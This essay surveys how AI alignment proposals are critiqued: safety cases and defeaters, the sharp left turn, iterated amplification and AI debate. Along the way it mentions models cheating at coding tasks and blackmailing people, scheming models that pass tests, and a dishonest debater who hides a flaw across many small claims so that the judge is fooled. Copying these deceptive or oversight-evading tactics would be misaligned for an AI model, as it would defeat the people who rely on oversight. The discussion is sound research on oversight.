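One of Demski's favourite examples is the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted source might take, instead of always choosing the best-scoring action. Suppose a trusted person would choose a catastrophic action once in a million times. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of that person's possible actions would choose a catastrophic one at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000 times. This holds even if nobody can define "catastrophic", as long as the assumption about the person is true. The guarantee weakens as the fraction gets smaller, and Demski likes that the theory makes precise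 how much optimisation is too much.

Demski also suggests measuring a plan's safety margin, the number of its assumptions that could fail without defeating the overall case. For example, a plan might have three arguments for safety, one relying on assumptions A and B, one on B and C, and one on A and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the safety margin is 1. A plan with a single argument has a margin of zero, though he says researchers would love to have even one.

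Overlapping arguments can make a large difference. If each assumption had an independent 90% chance of being true, an argument that needed all three would have about a 73% chance of holding. With the three overlapping arguments, at least one would hold about 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Much of this advantage disappears if the assumptions tend to fail together. Demski has a simpler worry, that authors can inflate the margin by lowering their standards. A paper might claim a margin of 6, but a reader with stricter standards may examine the details and find none of its arguments conclusive.

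### Soares's hard-bits test

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Nate Soares of MIRI judges about a dozen approaches by whether they address one problem. He expects AI systems to undergo a "sharp left turn", in which their capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond their training but their alignment doesn't. Methods that had seemed to work would stop working. He asks whether a line of research, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help people keep such a system directed at a goal of their choosing.

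This is a demanding version of the importance question, and it is separate from whether the research is likely to succeed. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions explores the idea that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so people might be able to identify the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares doubts that the idea is right in the way it would need to be, but he credits the work because he thinks success would solve a large part of the problem.

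He rejects ELK partly because the system might gain its new capabilities outside gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network a little at a time during training. Humanity accumulated much of its technological knowledge in culture, not in genes, and an AI system might similarly learn in ways that its developers' training process doesn't control. Training the system against bad behaviour might then not correct it quickly enough.

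Soares also expects the system's concepts to become unreadable. He imagines someone who scans animal brains throughout evolution and decodes the visual system quite well, then finds that the same tools can't interpret human reasoning about abstract mathematics. A reporter that kept up with the system might have to be extremely capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. He thinks ELK's supporters are assuming the hard problem away.

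Christiano replied that the Alignment Research Center already considers capabilities that generalise far outside training, such as long chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after release. Its researchers check whether an alignment method would generalise along with these capabilities, and add any gap to their list of problems. He said that developers would update the reporter as the model changes, rather than use a separate AI system to decode a finished mind from outside. The task is therefore to turn a good reporter into another good one after each small training step. He thought some of the other sources of capability posed real problems, but none that ruled out the approach. He asked Soares to describe what the system would be computing when the reporter failed.

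Another member of the ELK project objected that Soares was testing the plan against a problem it wasn't meant to solve. ELK was supposed to be one ingredient of outer alignment, while the sharp left turn was closer to a problem of inner alignment.

Wentworth defended Soares's approach, saying that the hardest part may be making a vague but recurring difficulty precise, and that researchers who work only on difficulties they can already describe would then never reach that part. Christiano answered that he would accept this argument if the sharp left turn summarised a pattern in how proposals had failed, but he knew of no proposals that had overcome the more concrete difficulties and then failed for this reason.

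Soares's verdict on ELK depends on how likely the sharp left turn is. One researcher he portrayed in an imaginary dialogue gave Soares's view around a 20% chance of being right, which would make the turn worth preparing for but wouldn't justify dismissing everything else. Soares acknowledges that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans. He based his ELK dialogue on another researcher because Christiano was on holiday when Soares tried to understand the proposal.

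### Safety cases and defeaters

A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs a standard for that decision. In 1965, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI. A developer might argue, for example, that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that strong controls would stop it from doing so.

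Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how to build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. In their hypothetical example, a company claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. The company breaks this into claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. It also has to state that these steps follow one another without delay, because otherwise the whole process could take longer than seven days even if each step met its deadline. The company supports the shutdown claim with a successful test of the emergency procedure and a further claim that the test represented real conditions.

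A reviewer attacks a safety case with defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. Attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses for long periods without anyone noticing, which counts against a claim that monitoring will detect every new attack within a day.
- An undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. A reviewer might show that the records of the shutdown test were incomplete.
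- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. Staff may have followed the procedure in a drill, but this doesn't show that they would follow it when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, for a fictional company called RobotCorp. It treats an unresolved defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that it will fail. The company can respond by adding evidence or by changing the system or the argument, and it may also accept a small remaining risk. Many of the defeaters would be fatal if RobotCorp relied only on its system being unable to cause harm, but they matter less because the company also relies on controls. Some doubts may be impossible to remove. For example,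 working with AI agents may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee, which the paper rates as a serious problem that better evidence or arguments cannot resolve.

Reviewers also have to check whether a piece of evidence makes any difference. If C is a claim and E is the evidence for it, one measure of what the evidence contributes is:

P(C | E) − P(C)

One standard is how much the evidence raises the probability of a claim, rather than how probable the claim is afterwards. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model isn't scheming, and the model then behaves well in a test. If a scheming model would be just as likely to behave well, the test adds no support for the claim, and the reviewer should still be 90% sure.

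Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues found that a fragment with seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach about 95% confidence overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Several arguments for the same claim might help, much as in Demski's safety margin, but only if they are really different. RobotCorp's list includes the objection that two of its claims rest on the same evaluation method, so a flaw in that method could defeat both.

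Safety engineers are wary of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one viewed them positively. Even the inventors of the method Barrett and colleagues used say its overall probabilities mean little in absolute terms. They recommend it for comparing arguments and deciding which doubts to work on.

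### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Developers who write a safety case usually hope to release the system, so Barrett and colleagues worry about motivated reasoning, in which people work towards a conclusion they want. They are particularly concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. They recommend giving some reviewers, including people from outside the company, the explicit job of finding flaws. Their concern comes from general research in psychology, which is a good reason for the precaution but doesn't show how badly the bias distorts safety cases in practice.

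Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, relate the problem to "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. They criticise much existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Too often, they argue, the case is only that the developer tested the finished system and couldn't find a problem. Aircraft makers run tests too, but their case for safety also rests on engineering decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards and record how they addressed them from the start of development, and to continue after release.

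They also discuss an objection from the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the complaint about a document written at the last minute, but the company would still write the case itself and have the same reasons to want a favourable answer. The outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend are more useful if work on the case starts early, because the company can still change the system easily when they find a problem.

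### Where the standards conflict

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, can succeed by one standard and fall far short by another. Soares supports the work but thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked after the sharp left turn, the system's design allowed people to aim it at a chosen concept, and people understood the system well enough to do so. He is sceptical of all three. A much more modest tool would be valuable to someone writing a safety case if it resolved a single doubt about whether the current model was hiding its abilities.

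Safety engineers and worst-case researchers can also disagree about the same risk. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company accept a remaining risk when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. A worst-case researcher would reject a general alignment method because of one plausible failure, however unlikely. Feakins and colleagues think the engineers' approach is hard to apply to extinction, because even a negligible probability multiplied by a seemingly infinite harm looks unacceptable.

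Demski finds value in plans that fail his own test. He says the high-level plans of Hubinger and Rohin Shah aren't robust, because they are extremely vague and depend on conditions that nobody knows how to achieve. But he still considers them useful because they show how solutions to smaller problems would have to fit together.

Soares doesn't require any single research programme to be likely to succeed. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each of which would solve a big part of the hard problem if it worked, he would start to think the odds might be good, even while expecting each one to fail. By Demski's standard, none of these agendas would be a robust plan until someone produced an argument that it was safe.

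## What makes a critique useful?

Researchers who invite criticism sometimes specify what kind they want. In early 2018, Paul Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI safety, iterated amplification, was doomed. In iterated amplification, each new system learns to do quickly what a person assisted by copies of the previous system did slowly. The approach includes the imitative version that Hubinger compared with recursive reward modelling.

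### Arguing both sides

Christiano already knew the approach had many possible problems. One was that some parts of human thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to break safely into smaller pieces. Another was that corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, might not survive repeated amplification. He was most interested in critics who would argue both sides by describing a problem, working through the plausible responses and showing that natural fixes keep failing.

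A commenter asked how anyone could show that no fix would work. Even if a critic defined the problem formally and proved that it had no solution, a different definition might capture the same problem and have one. Christiano agreed that a proof probably wouldn't convince him by itself, for this reason. He wanted informal reasoning that made a way round the problem look unlikely. He gave three examples of arguments that had changed his mind, none of which used heavy mathematics. After reading one of them, a comment on security amplification, he had lowered his overall goals, though he thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form. (Security amplification means combining many agents into a system that is harder to manipulate than any one of them.)

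He also told critics what kind of result would count. He hoped that as AI systems became more complex, the extra cost of aligning them would shrink towards zero as a proportion of the total. Evidence that it would stay at, say, one or ten times the cost of the unaligned system would make him pessimistic and qualify for the prize. If the extra cost grew faster than the cost of the unaligned system, he would consider the approach doomed. Few proposals include numbers like these, so critics usually have to guess which findings would matter to the author.

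Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, and William Saunders won $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano considered Saunders's post a clarification rather than a new observation, so a critique didn't have to be original to win.

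Langlois's argument is a good example of arguing both sides. In Christiano's scheme, each agent sees only a small piece of the input, too small to contain a message that could corrupt the agent. Langlois suspected that any such system that was useful for answering general questions would be Turing complete, meaning that a suitable input could make it carry out any computation. An attacker could then hide a harmful program in the input, and the agents would run it together even though none of them saw anything suspicious. Hackers already attack ordinary software in a similar way, by chaining harmless pieces of existing code into a harmful program.

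Accepting this weakness and hoping that malicious inputs are hard to find may not be enough. Langlois, crediting Saunders, pointed out that agents who see very little may also struggle to recognise such inputs. The restriction that protects each agent could therefore make the whole system less secure.

Langlois also had a broader doubt. He couldn't see why amplification would preserve alignment better than other designs. Another participant thought he might have partly misunderstood the process, which is supposed to pass on corrigibility rather than a person's values. Langlois replied that the same argument applied to corrigibility. Christiano gave the prize only for the first point. He had warned entrants that he might not be able to defend his choices, so the awards reflect what one researcher found helpful. He said the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where to explain his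 work better, but he did not say he was giving up the approach.

### One flaw, many plans

The person proposing a method can often get around a narrow counterexample by changing a detail. Abram Demski therefore argues, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, that a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. ARC's reviewers used such counterexamples to answer whole families of ELK entries at once.

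Demski also sees value in small technical objections. If someone who could have attacked the whole plan objects only to a detail, they probably find the plan plausible and want a more precise version. Some critics have a vague feeling that a plan is doomed but can find only small flaws. Demski thinks their objections are useful too, because they improve the plan if the feeling is wrong and slowly rule out one version after another if it is right.

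The best-documented case of a broad counterexample concerns AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In this scheme, two AI systems point out each other's errors to a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work when one system writes a large piece of software and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives a wrong result, and after a few exchanges the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

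Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could use a debate between two AIs to settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports the results of debates about physics problems in which people played all the roles. The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer, so they chose people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

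Dishonest debaters had several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. With AI debaters, developers could save a copy of the system when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. With human debaters, one solution was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

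Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
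- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which unless it can factor the number. The dishonest debater can also complain that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere. If the judge always believes such complaints, good arguments will lose, and if the judge never believes them, bad ones will win.

A similar trick works for almost any false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a claim A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, because F is false. The debater can split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small assertions, only one of which is false, and an opponent who checks a few at random will almost certainly find nothing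 wrong.

Irving and others had suggested years earlier that debate might fail when the best moves were too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano found that people could often create this situation with arguments in ordinary language, and as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. But a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments and was told that nobody had tested this systematically, which leaves a gap in their evidence.

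Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knew, as long as some argument for it, however long, had steps people could understand. They gave up this hope and came to think that judges should trust an argument only if debaters could find its flaws by searching at random, either because the argument was short or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by such arguments.

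The counterexample also threatened iterated amplification, which, like debate, depends on breaking questions into parts. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a set of smaller questions that the model can't answer. The critique meets Demski's standard because it damaged two of the field's leading proposals. Later researchers could also learn from it what a repaired version of debate would need, because Barnes and Christiano had described the arguments that would still be trustworthy.

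### Debate after the critique

A commenter responded by suggesting to Barnes and Christiano that both debaters write out their full arguments before they begin, and they agreed that this works when the arguments are short. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version a person can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others accepted this limit in a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater can always win without unreasonable effort, but the side making a claim has to write out the complete argument for it. In the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

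Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the step-by-step approach but changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

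Alice scores points for identifying errors in Bob's probabilities, and she scores more for bigger errors. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being wrong. Alice can't improve on this, so whichever part she chooses is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, his error in the next round is at most about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, and Bob doesn't have to find it.

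If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Bob must eventually contradict either his own earlier estimates or the human judge. More points are available each round, so Alice then wins more than she lost earlier.

This protection requires honest arguments to be stable. Suppose that each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the overall answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

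An argument with a low ρ is robust. For example, suppose the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. At least one-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, and ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 100, because small chances of error at each step can add up.

Under these rules, Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is necessary because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. Prover-estimator debate therefore deals with the danger that Barnes and Christiano found, but it still can't make use of the long, delicate honest arguments they had hoped to use.

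The new protocol needed correction too. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, published in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). In this version, Bob doesn't estimate probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims to examine.

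Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support some conclusion, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one by picking one of the 66 at random. If she had claimed only 50 of 99, one false example could reverse the result, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. He could instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

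When the argument has d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 300 times would expose the lie about 99% of the time. A person who instead checked every claim at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each step would have to read 970,299 claims.

The earlier protocol guaranteed only that honesty would win on average across many questions, and Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. In the new one, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. But both protocols rely on several assumptions.

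The most important assumption is that stable arguments exist for the questions people care about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to be common in fields like law and empirical science, where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is hard to reconcile with Barnes and Christiano's belief that many important decisions lack such arguments. Neither group has measured how often stable arguments are available, though this could determine how useful debate turns out to be.

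An honest Alice must also know the answers to her own smaller claims. In the mathematics, the human judge's verdicts count as the truth, so a bias that most people share would go uncorrected. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol based only on people's verdicts, with no assumptions about how they reach them, can do substantially better on the same problem. Researchers who want debate to cover more problems will therefore need to make and defend assumptions about human judgement. A theorem about the best way to play also doesn't show that developers can train real models to play that way.

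### Reconstructing an agenda before judging it

Barnes and Christiano criticised a proposal with written rules. The natural abstractions agenda was much harder to assess, because John Wentworth had developed it over several years in a long series of posts. Most of its definitions and proofs were informal, so readers could easily confuse what he had proved with what he only suspected. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) worked out what the agenda claimed before criticising it. They met Wentworth to check their understanding and showed him a draft.

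They separated two claims that people often treated as one. The first is that many different minds learn similar abstractions, meaning simplified descriptions of the world. The second is that a particular piece of mathematics, based on information that appears in many places at once, describes these abstractions well. Someone could accept the first and reject the second.

Chan, Lang and Jenner then broke these claims into smaller ones. For example, people and machines might notice different facts about a rotating gear, such as its speed or its temperature, but none of them would track the exact motion of a single atom inside it. This supports the idea that minds choose from a limited set of useful facts. It doesn't show that they divide those facts in the same way, because one mind could track speed and temperature separately while another tracked only some combination of the two. They also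 wrote formal proofs for some of Wentworth's results.

Their criticisms included the following:

- The theorems were about infinitely large systems, but real abstractions occur in finite ones.
- The results didn't explain how a mind would represent an abstraction.
- Several important claims had no theoretical support.
- Nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, it still hadn't produced a major experimental test.

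Wentworth accepted much of the critique. He agreed with its points about finite systems and representation, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he made one of the unsupported claims. But he had already been working on both of the theoretical gaps, so the critique didn't lead him to them.

Wentworth disagreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner about how to do research. He thought that adding formal detail before finding the right definitions wasted effort, and that academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend instead of getting to the truth quickly. For the same reason, he ran experiments when they would help him find the answer, not to convince others. Chan, Lang and Jenner accepted part of this but thought more precision would help him reach useful results sooner. They had also understood from his posts that much of the theoretical work was finished, but they expected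 most of the work to be in extending it to finite systems. Wentworth conceded that their instincts might be better than his, since finite systems had been harder than he expected.

The reconstruction made this exchange possible. Wentworth could accept or reject each criticism separately, and neither side had to spend much time arguing about what he had meant. But three researchers had to work through years of posts and write proofs for another person's theorems before they could publish their own opinion.

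### Does a critique have to be testable?

Wentworth's critics wanted more experiments but still took his theory seriously. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is much harsher about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods would give powerful AI systems alien preferences, and that the systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the company Mechanize, think a credible theory should make testable predictions about weaker systems too, though they don't expect evidence from a superintelligent AI. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

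Barnett and colleagues object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from current models. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendliness because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could be a poisoner, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. When models blackmail people or cheat at coding tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as support for their theory. Barnett and colleagues say these faults are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human-like motives better.

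One reply is that logical arguments are evidence too. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems. Sceptics often dismiss researchers' early examples as artificial, although the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was possible. The reply is strong when an argument explains why early tests would mislead, as arguments about deceptive models do. But anyone who uses it can't treat good behaviour as evidence, and needs some other reason to be confident of disaster.

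Another reply is that both sides have this problem. An optimist and a pessimist may agree that AI systems will become more capable and independent, and disagree only about how this ends. Until then they make the same predictions, so neither view is easier to test. This reply doesn't excuse a theory so vague that it would fit any observation, which is part of what Barnett and colleagues allege. But a precise claim may also be hard to test, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is very sure of it, though not a reason to think it false.

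How well people can test the book's theory depends partly on whether AI capabilities improve gradually, which is also a key question for Google DeepMind's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one try at aligning a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems, like a large company such as Microsoft, can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. People could test theories of misalignment during that period.

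Most critiques of alignment proposals claim much less than the book does. The RSA-2048 example, like Demski's point about wireheading, shows only what the rules fail to exclude, and anyone can check it by following the argument. A critic who says that a plan will almost certainly fail also has to justify the probability. When Christiano asked Soares to describe what an AI system would be computing after a sharp left turn, he wanted a case that others could examine, not an experiment.

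### Which critiques led to changes?

Four of the critiques in this section had a documented effect on someone's work. Christiano lowered his goals after a comment about security amplification. Barnes and Christiano's report led others to redesign debate. Chen, Li and Xun corrected a theorem and then developed a better protocol. Wentworth withdrew a claim he had stated too strongly. Each critique identified a specific claim or step the author could change.

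Broader criticisms had less visible influence. Wentworth kept his informal methods, and Christiano rejected Soares's case against ELK. This doesn't show that the critics were wrong, because they were asking researchers to change their view of the whole problem or their standards of evidence, which is a lot to expect from one exchange.

Four cases are too few to show that these critiques were useful because they were specific. The critics also had unusually good access to the people whose work they criticised. Barnes and Christiano were developing debate themselves, Chen, Li and Xun became co-authors of the paper they corrected, and Wentworth's critics met him in person. Christiano himself chose the example of a comment that had changed his mind. An equally specific critique from a stranger might have had no effect and would probably have left no public record.

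A critique can also take years to have an effect. The obfuscated arguments problem appeared in 2020, but doubly-efficient debate followed only in 2024 and prover-estimator debate in 2025. Anyone judging the critique in 2022 would have had little reason to count it as a success.

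## What do reviewers from a different school of thought add?

Several critics who changed somebody's work, such as Barnes and Christiano on debate, already shared that person's general approach. Reviewers from another school of thought might notice what the author's colleagues overlook, or they might only repeat that they dislike the approach. When LessWrong's organisers invited reviews of alignment posts, Rohin Shah expected such reviewers to only repeat their dislike. He often found alignment writing confused, or thought it made claims without arguing for them. But he said reviewers could fix this only if they had better judgement than the authors, which he thought unlikely.

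Another participant in *Review AI Alignment posts* replied that reviewers don't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. Shah conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems.

### The argument from different mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the flaws in a proposal. If they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing, and together they still miss 40%. If their errors are independent, only 16% of the flaws escape both of them (0.4 × 0.4). For cases in between, the share that both miss is

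p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. With r = 0.5, the two reviewers together miss 28%.

An outsider can therefore help even if they are the worse reviewer. Suppose an insider misses 40% of the flaws, an outsider misses 60%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 24%, slightly fewer than two insiders might miss if their errors partly overlap.

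People who learned about a problem from the same sources probably make some of the same mistakes, much as the entrants in the ELK contest produced similar proposals.

The calculation leaves out objections that turn out to be wrong. The participant who defended outside reviewers accepted that they would be no use if they made too many bad comments for every good one. The calculation also assumes that the author and the reviewer would agree on what counts as a flaw. Soares thinks a method is badly flawed if it can't survive a sharp left turn. Someone who considers such a turn unlikely can understand his critique and change nothing. Shah's prediction was largely about objections of this kind, which an author can accept only by changing their view of the whole problem.

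### Academics review MIRI's papers

In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and arranged an extensive review of MIRI's research. The work didn't fit neatly into any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it. MIRI submitted five papers or results from its agent foundations research. Four of these existed in writing, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer there, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

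The academics mainly helped assess how much progress MIRI had made, while the advisers also considered whether the research would reduce the risks from advanced AI. The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

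The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If this was right, the negative reviews were weak evidence about the research, since good work would probably have received them too. But researchers doing poor work could make the same prediction, and it would also come true.

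In its response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and their detail valuable, but disagreed about two papers that the academics had considered unimportant. These had led directly to a stronger result called logical induction, about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. MIRI staff later explained that the two papers took simple approaches that had proved hard to reconcile, and that separating these approaches was a key step towards the new result. The academics couldn't have known this, because MIRI hadn't yet written up logical induction and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

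The next year, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety reviewed logical induction very favourably. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this review was one of two main reasons it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. The other was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall because of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

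The two rounds of review show how much a verdict can depend on which papers outsiders see, and when. They don't show that the first reviewers were wrong, since the later reviewer was judging a different result. The reviews changed what the funder did, but MIRI didn't credit them with any change in its research.

Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers and had thought about these topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. But he had also worked with MIRI, so he may have shared more of its assumptions. These explanations for his optimism are hard to tell apart, and a funder faces the same difficulty whenever it has to choose between a reviewer who knows a school well and one who is independent of it.

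### DeepMind's verdicts on "AGI Ruin"

A more detailed exchange between schools began with "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 arguments that AGI is likely to end in disaster. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each argument from "agree" to "disagree" and published their ratings and comments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

The team listed nine arguments that drew the most agreement. For example, members accepted that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training a system on a precise objective doesn't ensure that the system will pursue it. Only four drew the most disagreement, while sixteen divided the team, so even reviewers from the same organisation can hold quite different views about what makes alignment hard.

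Many of the disagreements came from Yudkowsky's claim that somebody will need to use a powerful AI system for a "pivotal act", a large task that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The team agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but rejected the idea that a few people would end it with one dramatic action. Some members thought that people could end it through cooperation, perhaps with help from AI systems too limited to be dangerous. They therefore rejected some of his later arguments about how powerful and dangerous the system would have to be, or accepted them only when assuming that a pivotal act is necessary.

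The team also found that its rating scale mixed up two questions. Members often agreed with an argument as stated but thought it mattered less than Yudkowsky did. Their comments include these examples:

| Yudkowsky's claim | Why a respondent who mostly agreed was less worried |
|---|---|
| Some problems will first appear only in dangerous settings | Researchers can create similar examples earlier |
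| Human raters make systematic errors | Overseers with better tools might be smarter than the model, so it couldn't easily exploit their errors |
| Finding out that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people doesn't show how to build a stronger one that isn't | The discovery would drastically change how AI companies and governments discuss the risk |

Each of these comments identifies a step that Yudkowsky would have to defend, which is more useful than just saying he is too pessimistic. The organiser later thought that separate scores for the statement and its implications would have worked better.

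The team listed several cruxes, including whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly and whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become good at deception. It also listed possible consequences for its own work, such as better monitoring of capabilities and more interpretability research. The organiser later wrote that the team was working on basically all of these, but it had already been doing some of them, so the exercise may not have been the cause. The organiser had hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but apparently none did.

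### Christiano and Conjecture

A conversation lets the other side reply, which a written survey does not. On 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano discussed alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company that held a series of such conversations with people from other organisations. Christiano began by saying that Alfour probably knew his views better than he knew Alfour's.

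Christiano and Alfour first seemed to disagree about how much investment would go to alignment. Christiano predicted 5–50%, and Alfour predicted 1–5%. But Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of this spending as real alignment work, and Alfour agreed, so the two estimates were partly about different things.

They also cleared up a misunderstanding about Christiano's approach to supervision, in which a planning AI proposes actions and a supervisor AI helps people judge them. Alfour asked how the supervisor would learn techniques that the planner picked up from its environment, such as using a calculator. Christiano explained that the two would be parts of the same model and see the same data. An outside reviewer who hadn't asked might have spent most of a critique on a problem that this design doesn't have.

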